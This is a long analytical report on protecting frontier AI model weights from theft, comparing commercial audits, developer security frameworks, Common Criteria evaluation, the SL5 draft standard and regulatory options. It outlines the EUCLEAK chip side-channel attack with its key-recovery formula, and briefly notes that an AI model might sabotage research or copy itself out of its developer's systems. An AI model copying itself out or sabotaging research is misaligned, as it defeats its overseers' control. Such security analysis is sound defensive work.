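However, a SOC 2 auditor judges controls against the company's commitments to customers, who mostly want their own data kept private. A thief could copy the weights without causing the company to break these commitments, so the auditor might test who can read customers' conversations but not who can copy the weights. OpenAI may have listed the weights as confidential information in its system description, in which case the auditor should have considered them.

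Protecting only some of the copies also has limited value, because a thief needs just one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer keeps the same weights in five environments, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 per cent. If an audit led to perfect security in two of the environments, the chance would still be 1 − 0.95^3, or 14 per cent. The benefit would be even smaller if the attacker could tell which environments were weaker.

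OpenAI also says the infrastructure for its products runs on cloud providers. Those providers are therefore probably responsible for some of the physical protection of its weights, and OpenAI's SOC 2 report may not cover that part.

### The protections OpenAI describes

The framework's list of protections for unreleased weights is more informative than its references to certificates. OpenAI says it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and logs access in detail. It also says that staff need more than a password to get access, and that more than one person has to approve it.

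Unlike ordinary access controls, the approval rule would force a state that had recruited one engineer to also recruit or deceive a colleague, or find a way around the approval system. Anthropic has a similar rule. Its *Transparency Hub*, updated on 23 July 2026, says that "two-party controls" protect its models.

Encryption in storage and in transit helps against someone who steals a disk or taps a cable. It doesn't normally protect the weights while a chip is using them, because the chip needs them in readable form. Some hardware can also protect data during use. OpenAI doesn't list this protection, but it says its list is incomplete.

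OpenAI also runs models in restricted environments that limit outgoing traffic by default. This is a promising defence because weights are large files. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief who could send out 100 megabits a second unnoticed would need about 44 hours to copy them. At 1 megabit a second, the same theft would take about six months, giving the company far more time to notice.

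The strength of this control therefore depends on the limit, which OpenAI does not give. A SOC 2 auditor could confirm that the limit exists and that staff approve changes to it, but neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 sets a maximum.

### What Anthropic's commercial scope leaves out

Anthropic's documents leave similar gaps. The company describes its certificate list as relating to commercial products, which leaves unclear whether the audits included training clusters or unreleased models. Its *Transparency Hub* says that independent assessors evaluate "the effectiveness of our cybersecurity measures" and directs readers to the resulting attestations and compliance documents. Readers interested in weight security would still need to find out which measures the assessors evaluated.

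The hub also presents ISO 42001 as independent validation of Anthropic's "risk frameworks", although that standard sets no level of protection for weights.

In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for data-centre and platform security to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety targets, because it was building more of its own data centres. An audit completed before a site opened could not have tested the guards, locks or equipment there. The auditor might examine them later if the company added the site to the audit's scope.

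Anthropic also relies on other companies' certificates. Suppliers that store its data or host its infrastructure must undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications, each with its own scope.

### Which attackers the developers plan for

The security section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions insiders but not states. The company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, says that OpenAI chooses security controls using "relevant security threat models", meaning descriptions of who might attack and how. It requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, but the security standard for such models does not specify which attackers it should stop.

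A company has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret. Naming the kinds of attacker it expects to stop would reveal much less, and Anthropic has named them for some time.

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required the company to check whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" before it could meet its ASL-3 security standard. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. The standard covered state hackers who used broad, untargeted techniques, but excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. A later standard, ASL-4, was meant to protect against theft by states.

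Anthropic replaced this approach with version 3 of the policy in February 2026. In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

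| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Take precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Probably reach roughly RAND SL4 |
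| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious security research projects, and log and analyse all critical AI development | Probably reach roughly RAND SL4, and defend against attackers backed by leading states |

The gap is clearest in the second row. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need about SL4 to handle models that could help develop new biological weapons, but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. It may well do more, since it also says in the policy that it will use the industry recommendations to guide its planning.

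Anthropic justifies the separation by citing a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused to improve its safety measures while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument applies better to pausing development than to protecting weights, because a company's good security protects its model from theft whatever its rivals do. It has some force for weight security if strict rules would slow research so much that a less careful rival took the lead.

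OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, have also made some protections depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels from about RAND SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's capabilities, but said the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

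#### Anthropic's timetable

In the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Neither statement is a promise to stop a leading state.

Anthropic hopes to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements for its weights and training systems by 1 July 2027. But it thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for that capability, which could therefore arrive months before the July date. Anthropic does not say in its public roadmap that completing the improvements would bring it to SL4.

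Anthropic is also studying more extreme measures. In one project, it is testing how its work would change if its systems had no outside network connection. RAND's SL5 requires such isolation for most weights. In May 2026, the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on equally strict physical security.

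A second project checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal tampering, but it would not stop a thief from copying the model.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Anthropic also lists its certificates for customers, but those certificates do not address the state-sponsored attackers it warns investors about.

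The warning is good evidence that Anthropic considers theft by a state a serious possibility, but it is not an admission that the company's security is poor. American companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly because investors might sue over one they left out. Zhou also notes that much of the prospectus's language about China is typical of such lists.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the prospectus also says that the company postponed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. This is better evidence of commitment than a certificate, because a company that cared little about its weights could still pay for an audit but would be much less willing to fall a month behind its rivals.

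The delay also implies that Anthropic thought its existing safeguards were inadequate for the new model. A customer could not have learned this from the certificates on Anthropic's list. The length of the delay does not show which attackers the new safeguards could stop.

Anthropic also warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Audits run on a much slower cycle, so by the time a customer reads a SOC 2 report, the developer may be protecting a model far more valuable than any it had during the period the report covers.

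### Independent checks beyond the certificates

OpenAI says it validates its security with internal and external assessments, including penetration tests and red teaming, in which specialists act as attackers. These tests could be much better evidence about weight security than either certificate, depending on how skilled the attackers were, how long they had and whether they tried to copy weights. OpenAI's framework gives none of these details.

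At an AI company, "red teaming" can also mean testing the safeguards against misuse of its models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal for "world-class internal red-teaming". It had built an automated system that looked for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. This is an impressive result about misuse of the models, but it provides very little evidence about whether an intruder could steal them.

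Anthropic has two further outside checks that differ usefully from a commercial audit. The first is a review of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These reports describe its security measures and other safeguards. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They see a version with very few redactions and publish their criticisms. This addresses some of the problems with the client choosing and paying the auditor, although Anthropic still selects the reviewers, with the approval of the trust that helps oversee it.

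Anthropic's policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits important information. The trust can also request a review at other times. Reviewers need experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, but they may not be experts in defending a network against spies. They could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning about theft makes sense, but the policy doesn't require them to attempt a theft.

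For the other check, a third party reviews roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The policy says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In this respect it resembles an ISO 27001 audit.

### Outside estimates and a theft at Google

Outsiders have estimated the developers' security levels, but the public cannot check these estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart put most frontier developers at the end of SL2, moving toward SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, while some still seemed to be much lower. She said this was her own estimate and that companies did not publish such information.

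Eighteen months later, the *Financial Times* report of December 2026, citing two unnamed people, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The two estimates are fairly consistent. They could mean the companies made little progress, but they come from different people, who may have applied RAND's levels differently. Attackers have also improved since then, so a company may have to strengthen its defences just to stay at the same level.

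Thiergart works with the companies and probably knows more than most outsiders. She also leads a campaign for stronger security, which may affect how she judges their current efforts. Even by her most favourable estimate, the leading companies would fall short of SL4.

If the weaker developers Thiergart had in mind also hold SOC 2 reports, then developers with the same certification span at least two security levels, and the certificates do not show the difference. She did not name the developers, so this is only a possibility.

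Thiergart also mentions a theft at Google, which she says many people regard as a leader in security. In her account, an engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design. Monitoring for unusual downloads or tighter limits on what one person could read might have helped. The documents were not model weights, and Thiergart does not say whether a state directed the theft.

A theft of this kind is hard to prevent with ordinary employment checks. Government security clearances are far more thorough, but Thiergart thinks the American process is too slow for AI companies, which employ many people from other countries and cannot easily replace them.

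Anthropic's prospectus describes a different kind of incident. According to Zhou, the company said it had determined in September 2025 that a hacking group supported by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and that a few attempts succeeded. The hackers misused Anthropic's product and did not need to break into its network or steal a model. Still, if Anthropic's attribution is correct, the case suggests that at least one state-backed group already knows how useful these models are.

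### Basic discipline or false comfort

The certificates do cover concerns that many customers have. A hospital that sends patients' records to a chatbot wants to know whether the developer controls access to them and handles incidents properly, and SOC 2 and ISO 27001 provide some evidence about that. Neither developer claims on its certificate page that an auditor tested its resistance to a foreign intelligence service.

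A frontier developer without these certificates would also deserve suspicion. It would be turning away business customers, and it might have failed an audit or never put basic controls in place. But it might have an innocent reason, such as being too new to have finished its first audit or not selling to businesses.

Critics worry more when the same certificates appear in a discussion of catastrophic risk. The best example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains to regulators and the public how the company handles severe risks and cites SOC 2 and ISO 27001 to support its account of security. A policymaker who does not know how those audits work could take them as independent confirmation that the weights are safe.

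OpenAI lists the audits alongside penetration tests, red teaming and specific protections for weights, and never claims that the audits are enough, which is a good defence against a charge of deception. Readers can still get the wrong impression, because outsiders can recognise and check the certificates more easily than anything else on the list, while the more relevant tests are secret.

Commercial certifications are useful evidence about the protection of customers' data, as their defenders argue, but the critics are right that they are weak evidence about whether a state could steal model weights. A regulator could accept a SOC 2 report as evidence that a developer has basic security routines, and ask for separate evidence about theft by a state. Anthropic's roadmap and prospectus show that a certified developer can be fairly open about this difference. OpenAI could make its framework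 much clearer by adding a sentence on which attackers its weight protections are meant to stop.

### What the full reports could reveal

Both companies direct people who want more information to a trust portal, and Anthropic accepts requests there for copies of its compliance documents. A reader who obtained a full SOC 2 report could look for answers to several questions about weights:

- **Does the system description include training clusters and stored checkpoints?** If it covers only the servers that answer customers, the auditor had no reason to test access to unreleased models.
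- **Does it name weights as confidential information?** This would make it more likely that the auditor tested who could copy them.
- **Who can copy weights from production servers?** The tests might cover approval by two people, limits on outgoing traffic or alerts about large transfers.
- **Which suppliers did the company carve out?** The reader would then need the cloud providers' reports to learn about the buildings and hardware.
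- **What exceptions did the auditor find?** One late approval for access to weights could matter more than ten late training courses.
- **When did the period end?** The developer may have opened new data centres or trained a more valuable model since then.

The exact scope on an ISO 27001 certificate would show whether the certification covers research as well as products. The most useful document would be the company's risk assessment, which should show whether the company considered theft by a state, how likely it thought this was and who accepted the remaining risk. Companies rarely give customers this document because it would also help an attacker.

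Good answers to these questions could make a reader considerably more confident that the developer applies its basic controls to its weights. To learn whether those controls would stop a state, the reader would also need the results of the developer's penetration tests and red-team exercises, including what resources the testers had and how close they came to copying the weights.

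## Evaluations that specify the attacker

Under the Common Criteria, the international rules for evaluating security products, evaluators attack the product themselves and judge whether it can resist an attacker of a stated strength. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 require neither step. Laboratories have applied the method most thoroughly to the chips in bank cards and passports, and it is much harder to apply to a company.

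### How evaluators score an attack

The Common Criteria have five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN 1 to AVA_VAN 5. Evaluators look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and score the "attack potential" that each successful attack requires, with higher scores for harder attacks. They add up points for the time, expertise and equipment the attack needs, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how hard it is to get access to the product.

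GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, lists the minimum and maximum points for most of these factors. The table applies these values to two hypothetical attacks that need only ordinary equipment, which adds no points.

| Factor | Range of points | Quick job | Long project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | Under a week: 1 | Over six months: 19 |
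| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | Multiple experts: 8 | Multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Difficult: 10 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Total | | 19 | 27 |

Under the general method, a product meets level 3 if every successful attack scores at least 14. The threshold is 20 for level 4 and 25 for level 5. A product with the first weakness could therefore pass at level 3 but not at level 4 or 5. The long project scores 27, so evaluators could certify the product at level 5 even if they knew the project would work.

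Even a product with a top certificate may be open to attack, but the known attacks take a lot of effort. A buyer worried about state attackers will still find this far more useful than a clean SOC 2 report, because they can compare the required effort with a particular attacker's resources.

However, attacks much smaller than the largest state operations already get the scale's maximum points for time and expertise. An attack gets 19 points for time whether it takes seven months or ten years, and 8 for expertise whether it needs a few specialists or hundreds. RAND's OC5 operation has 1,000 people and several years.

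ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes scoring rules specific to smartcards in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). Evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. According to GlobalPlatform, an attack that takes more than four months to find gets 6 points for that time, and one that takes less than a day to repeat gets 3. The distinction is useful because an intelligence service can spend months developing an attack and then use it on many targets.

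### What the EU requires at "high"

The EU's certification scheme for digital products, the EUCC, uses the Common Criteria. It issues certificates at two assurance levels, "substantial" (AVA_VAN 1 or 2) and "high" (AVA_VAN 3, 4 or 5). According to the regulation, as consolidated on EUR-Lex (2025), an AVA_VAN level indicates how much evaluation work went into determining a product's resistance.

Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the law behind the scheme, evaluations at the "high" level should minimise the risk of state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. Evaluators must check for publicly known flaws, test the security functions, and use penetration tests to assess resistance to skilled attackers. The EUCC also forbids companies from assessing their own products, according to the recitals reproduced on the Norwegian website Europalov.

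These requirements are much stricter than those for SOC 2, but "high" covers a wide range. Under the general scoring method, a product with the 19-point weakness could get a "high" certificate at AVA_VAN 3, even though a team of experts could exploit it in less than a week once they had access. A buyer worried about state attackers should check the AVA_VAN number as well as the "high" label.

### The flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

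The payment terminal case is weak evidence against the Common Criteria, because no government body had checked the laboratory's work. A flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon is a more serious failure, because those chips had official certificates at high levels.

Roche (2024) estimates in *EUCLEAK* that the flaw existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the affected software went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and nearly 30 reviews to maintain existing certificates. The paper's abstract says all the evaluations were at the highest level, but the body says some were at AVA_VAN 4 and the rest at AVA_VAN 5. The AVA_VAN 4 evaluations were for trusted platform modules, chips that help computers start up securely.

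Roche, of the French security laboratory NinjaLab, demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to prove their identity when they log in. The device holds a private key, *d*, which should never leave the chip. To sign a message, the chip picks a new secret number, *k*, and produces two numbers, *r* and *s*, that other computers can see:

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here *h* is a digest of the message, *N* is a public constant, and "mod N" means the remainder after division by *N*. The number k⁻¹ is the one that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k*. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

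d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

The time Infineon's software took to calculate k⁻¹ varied slightly with *k*. Roche held a probe near the chip, measured these differences in its electromagnetic emissions, and used them to work out the private key. With that key, an attacker can make a working copy of the device's login for an account.

The research took two years, but the attacker needs the device for only a few minutes. The calculations afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche thinks more engineering could cut this to under an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. A better oscilloscope added about €30,000, though Roche is confident the cheaper one would have been enough. Even with the staff time, a state could easily afford this.

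All 80 evaluations missed this flaw, which is hard to explain as bad luck if each was a fresh and serious search for it. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it is 0.95^80, or 1.7 per cent. If each had only a 1 per cent chance, it is 45 per cent. Either each evaluation was very unlikely to find the flaw, or the evaluations were not independent. They may have shared methods or relied on earlier results for the same software, so the 80 certificates could provide much less evidence than 80 separate investigations would.

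Roche lists other flaws, including ROCA and TPM-Fail, that independent researchers found in highly evaluated security devices. In 2021, NinjaLab published an attack on a chip in Google's Titan security key. The attack required about ten hours with the device.

These failures do not show that the evaluations are useless, because the public does not know how many flaws evaluators caught before the chips went on sale. EUCLEAK requires the attacker to get hold of the device, open its case and, for many accounts, know the owner's password. Roche advises people to keep using the affected devices because they still protect against fraudulent login pages. Infineon had tested a patch by July 2024, about three months after NinjaLab began reporting the flaw. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later use different software.

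*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work at the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack. Publishing a method lets other laboratories check it, which is rarely possible with the evidence behind a company's security audit.

### Why a chip is easier to evaluate than a company

Makers of secure chips keep them simple. Roche describes a chip that creates and stores keys, signs documents, checks signatures and does little else. An evaluator can buy more chips, cut them open and destroy them without disturbing a customer. Under the smartcard rules, evaluators can also use samples with known secrets, which makes it easier to tell whether an attack has worked.

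A company has thousands of machines and programs, and the interactions between these components matter as much as the components themselves. Ten components can interact in 45 pairs, while 1,000 can interact in 499,500. A state can also deceive or recruit employees, and an evaluator cannot test their resistance by bribing a sample of engineers until one accepts.

Companies also change constantly, and an AI developer may change its software many times a day. Even a Common Criteria certificate, which applies to a particular version of a product, needs rules for what happens after an update. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the EUCC's rules on "assurance continuity", which means keeping a certificate valid as the product changes.

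The scoring method already fits connected devices poorly, and they are much simpler than companies. GlobalPlatform notes that remote attacks usually matter more than physical ones for these devices, and that the method does not really consider attacks with several parts. A state operation against a company is likely to have several parts. The attackers might steal a password, use it to reach an internal system and then exploit an unknown flaw there.

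A developer could make its most sensitive systems more like chips. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes small, purpose-built sites for running AI models. The sites would have only the necessary features, fixed software, few connections and tight limits on physical access, and critical components would have mathematical proofs of correctness. These restrictions would make the sites easier to evaluate but unsuitable for much of a developer's ordinary work.

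### A draft standard for the strongest attackers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to specify an attacker for a whole AI site. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, published it as a preliminary draft in March 2026. It adopts RAND's OC5 operation as the main threat and considers a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research, when its models could be valuable enough to justify such an attack.

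The draft covers model weights, the research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, and the models' inputs and outputs. It requires developers to protect these from tampering and disruption as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that an AI model might try to sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems, but they leave specific measures against this to later versions.

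The standard adapts 43 controls from a NIST catalogue and its supplement on supply chains. They fall into ten families.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights |
| Supply chain | 9 | Inspectors check critical components for tampering before use |
| Acquisition | 5 | Contracts for AI chips require specific security features |
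| System integrity | 5 | AI chips run only code with an approved digital signature |
| Access control | 4 | Two people authorise sensitive operations on weights |
| Physical protection | 3 | Secure zones have interlocking double doors |
| Personnel security | 3 | The company screens staff again every 13 to 18 months |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs on systems with access to weights |
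| Identification | 1 | AI chips verify each other before exchanging data |
| Programme management | 1 | A team covering security, law and personnel handles insider threats |

SOC 2 examinations also cover many of these subjects, but specifying the attacker leads to much stricter controls. A SOC 2 auditor may accept locked doors and visitor records. Under the SL5 draft, secure zones are shielded against stray signals, contain no wireless devices, and have no windows unless safety rules require them. Racks that process the most sensitive models must reduce the power of their emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, across a wide range of frequencies.

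The network that holds the models has no connection to the outside. Within it, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. If staff need to move more data out of an enclave than its connection allows, they must carry it on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training a model across several sites impractical.

The task force chose measures that take years to prepare. A developer cannot quickly rebuild a data centre to intelligence-agency standards, and chip makers have to include security features in a design before they manufacture it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

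### What the SL5 draft does not provide

Version 0.1 is only part of a standard. SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to explain later how they fit together. The draft also leaves some important numbers to the developer. For example, it requires a hardware limit on data leaving an enclave but does not specify the limit or how long it must prevent a theft.

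Some requirements may be beyond a private company. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can ever be good enough for this threat, or whether governments would have to help. They also say nobody has a reliable way to detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker.

The biggest gap for customers and regulators is verification. Under the draft, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies that a secure zone meets the physical requirements. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The draft also requires tests of whether data can leave the network, but does not specify how often to run them or what skill and budget the testers should have. It has no procedure for an outsider to judge whether the whole site has reached SL5.

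The SL5 draft specifies much stronger defences than ISO 27001, but an ISO 27001 certificate has the advantage of being checked by someone outside the company. A developer could currently declare for itself that it meets the SL5 draft. An updated web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), still has 43 controls.

Other organisations are working on related standards. For a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework for AI data centres from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft on the subject, was published the same month. The law firm Wiley's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, says the final version could become part of government contracts.

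Such standards could fill a gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to training checkpoints.

### Who would check the developers

A standard needs someone to enforce it. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues designed three hypothetical regulatory regimes for AI developers and compared them with self-regulation. They based this work on American security rules in seven other fields and on interviews with experts.

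| Approach | Main checks | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Government inspections and penetration tests | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation to supply the government | Accredited private assessors and regular scans | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Private auditors and regular scans | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
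| Self-regulation with government help | No formal compliance checks | Low | Low | High |

Of the four regimes, only the government-enforced one explicitly aims to protect models across the whole industry from states. Congress would create a regulator to divide developers into tiers by how much computation they used to train their models. Developers in the top tier would have to show that they could prevent sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering weights, but could choose their own methods.

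Testers from the NSA or CISA could then attack the developer's systems and report the results to the regulator. They would probably imitate a foreign intelligence service much better than a commercial tester with two weeks and a narrow scope could. Mitch and colleagues say the tests should be more sophisticated for riskier developers, but do not specify a budget or duration.

The regulator could also punish failures. For the worst violations, Mitch and colleagues suggest a fine starting at $10 million, plus, for example, $5 million for each further day. Thirty further days would bring the fine to $160 million. They also suggest capping fines at a percentage of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent, so only a company with revenue of at least $8 billion would pay the full amount. The regulator could also stop a developer from training or releasing models, which might matter more to a company racing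 its rivals.

Under the industry-led regime, a consortium of developers would write the rules and accredit the auditors. Joining would be voluntary, so the consortium might keep its standards low to attract members. Its main penalties would be loss of the certificate and bad publicity. Mitch and colleagues point out that industry-run schemes for payment cards and the electricity grid depend on powers authorised by government, which an AI consortium would lack.

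They also give the best argument for the industry-led approach. Developers understand their own systems and may know which measures would improve security most for the money. Companies that helped write the rules might take them more seriously, whereas a government regime could encourage companies to do the minimum needed to pass. The government might also lack the expertise to keep its requirements up to date.

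The government-enforced regime is rated "high", above the regime for government suppliers, largely because it would cover every high-risk developer and have stronger enforcement powers. Its strictest requirements would aim for roughly SL3 and SL4, while the supplier regime would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret data. But the supplier regime would cover only developers that chose to do that work.

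The main objection to this regime is its cost. Developers would have to pay for stronger defences, prepare for inspections and report to the regulator every quarter, which could slow research and favour large companies. Small American defence contractors already report that security rules keep them out of government work. Mitch and colleagues try to limit the burden by reserving the strictest requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but they still expect their regime to cost the industry more than the alternatives. They think the expense may be justified if stolen or misused models could cause a catastrophe, because the public would bear most of the harm, so developers have too little reason to pay to prevent it.
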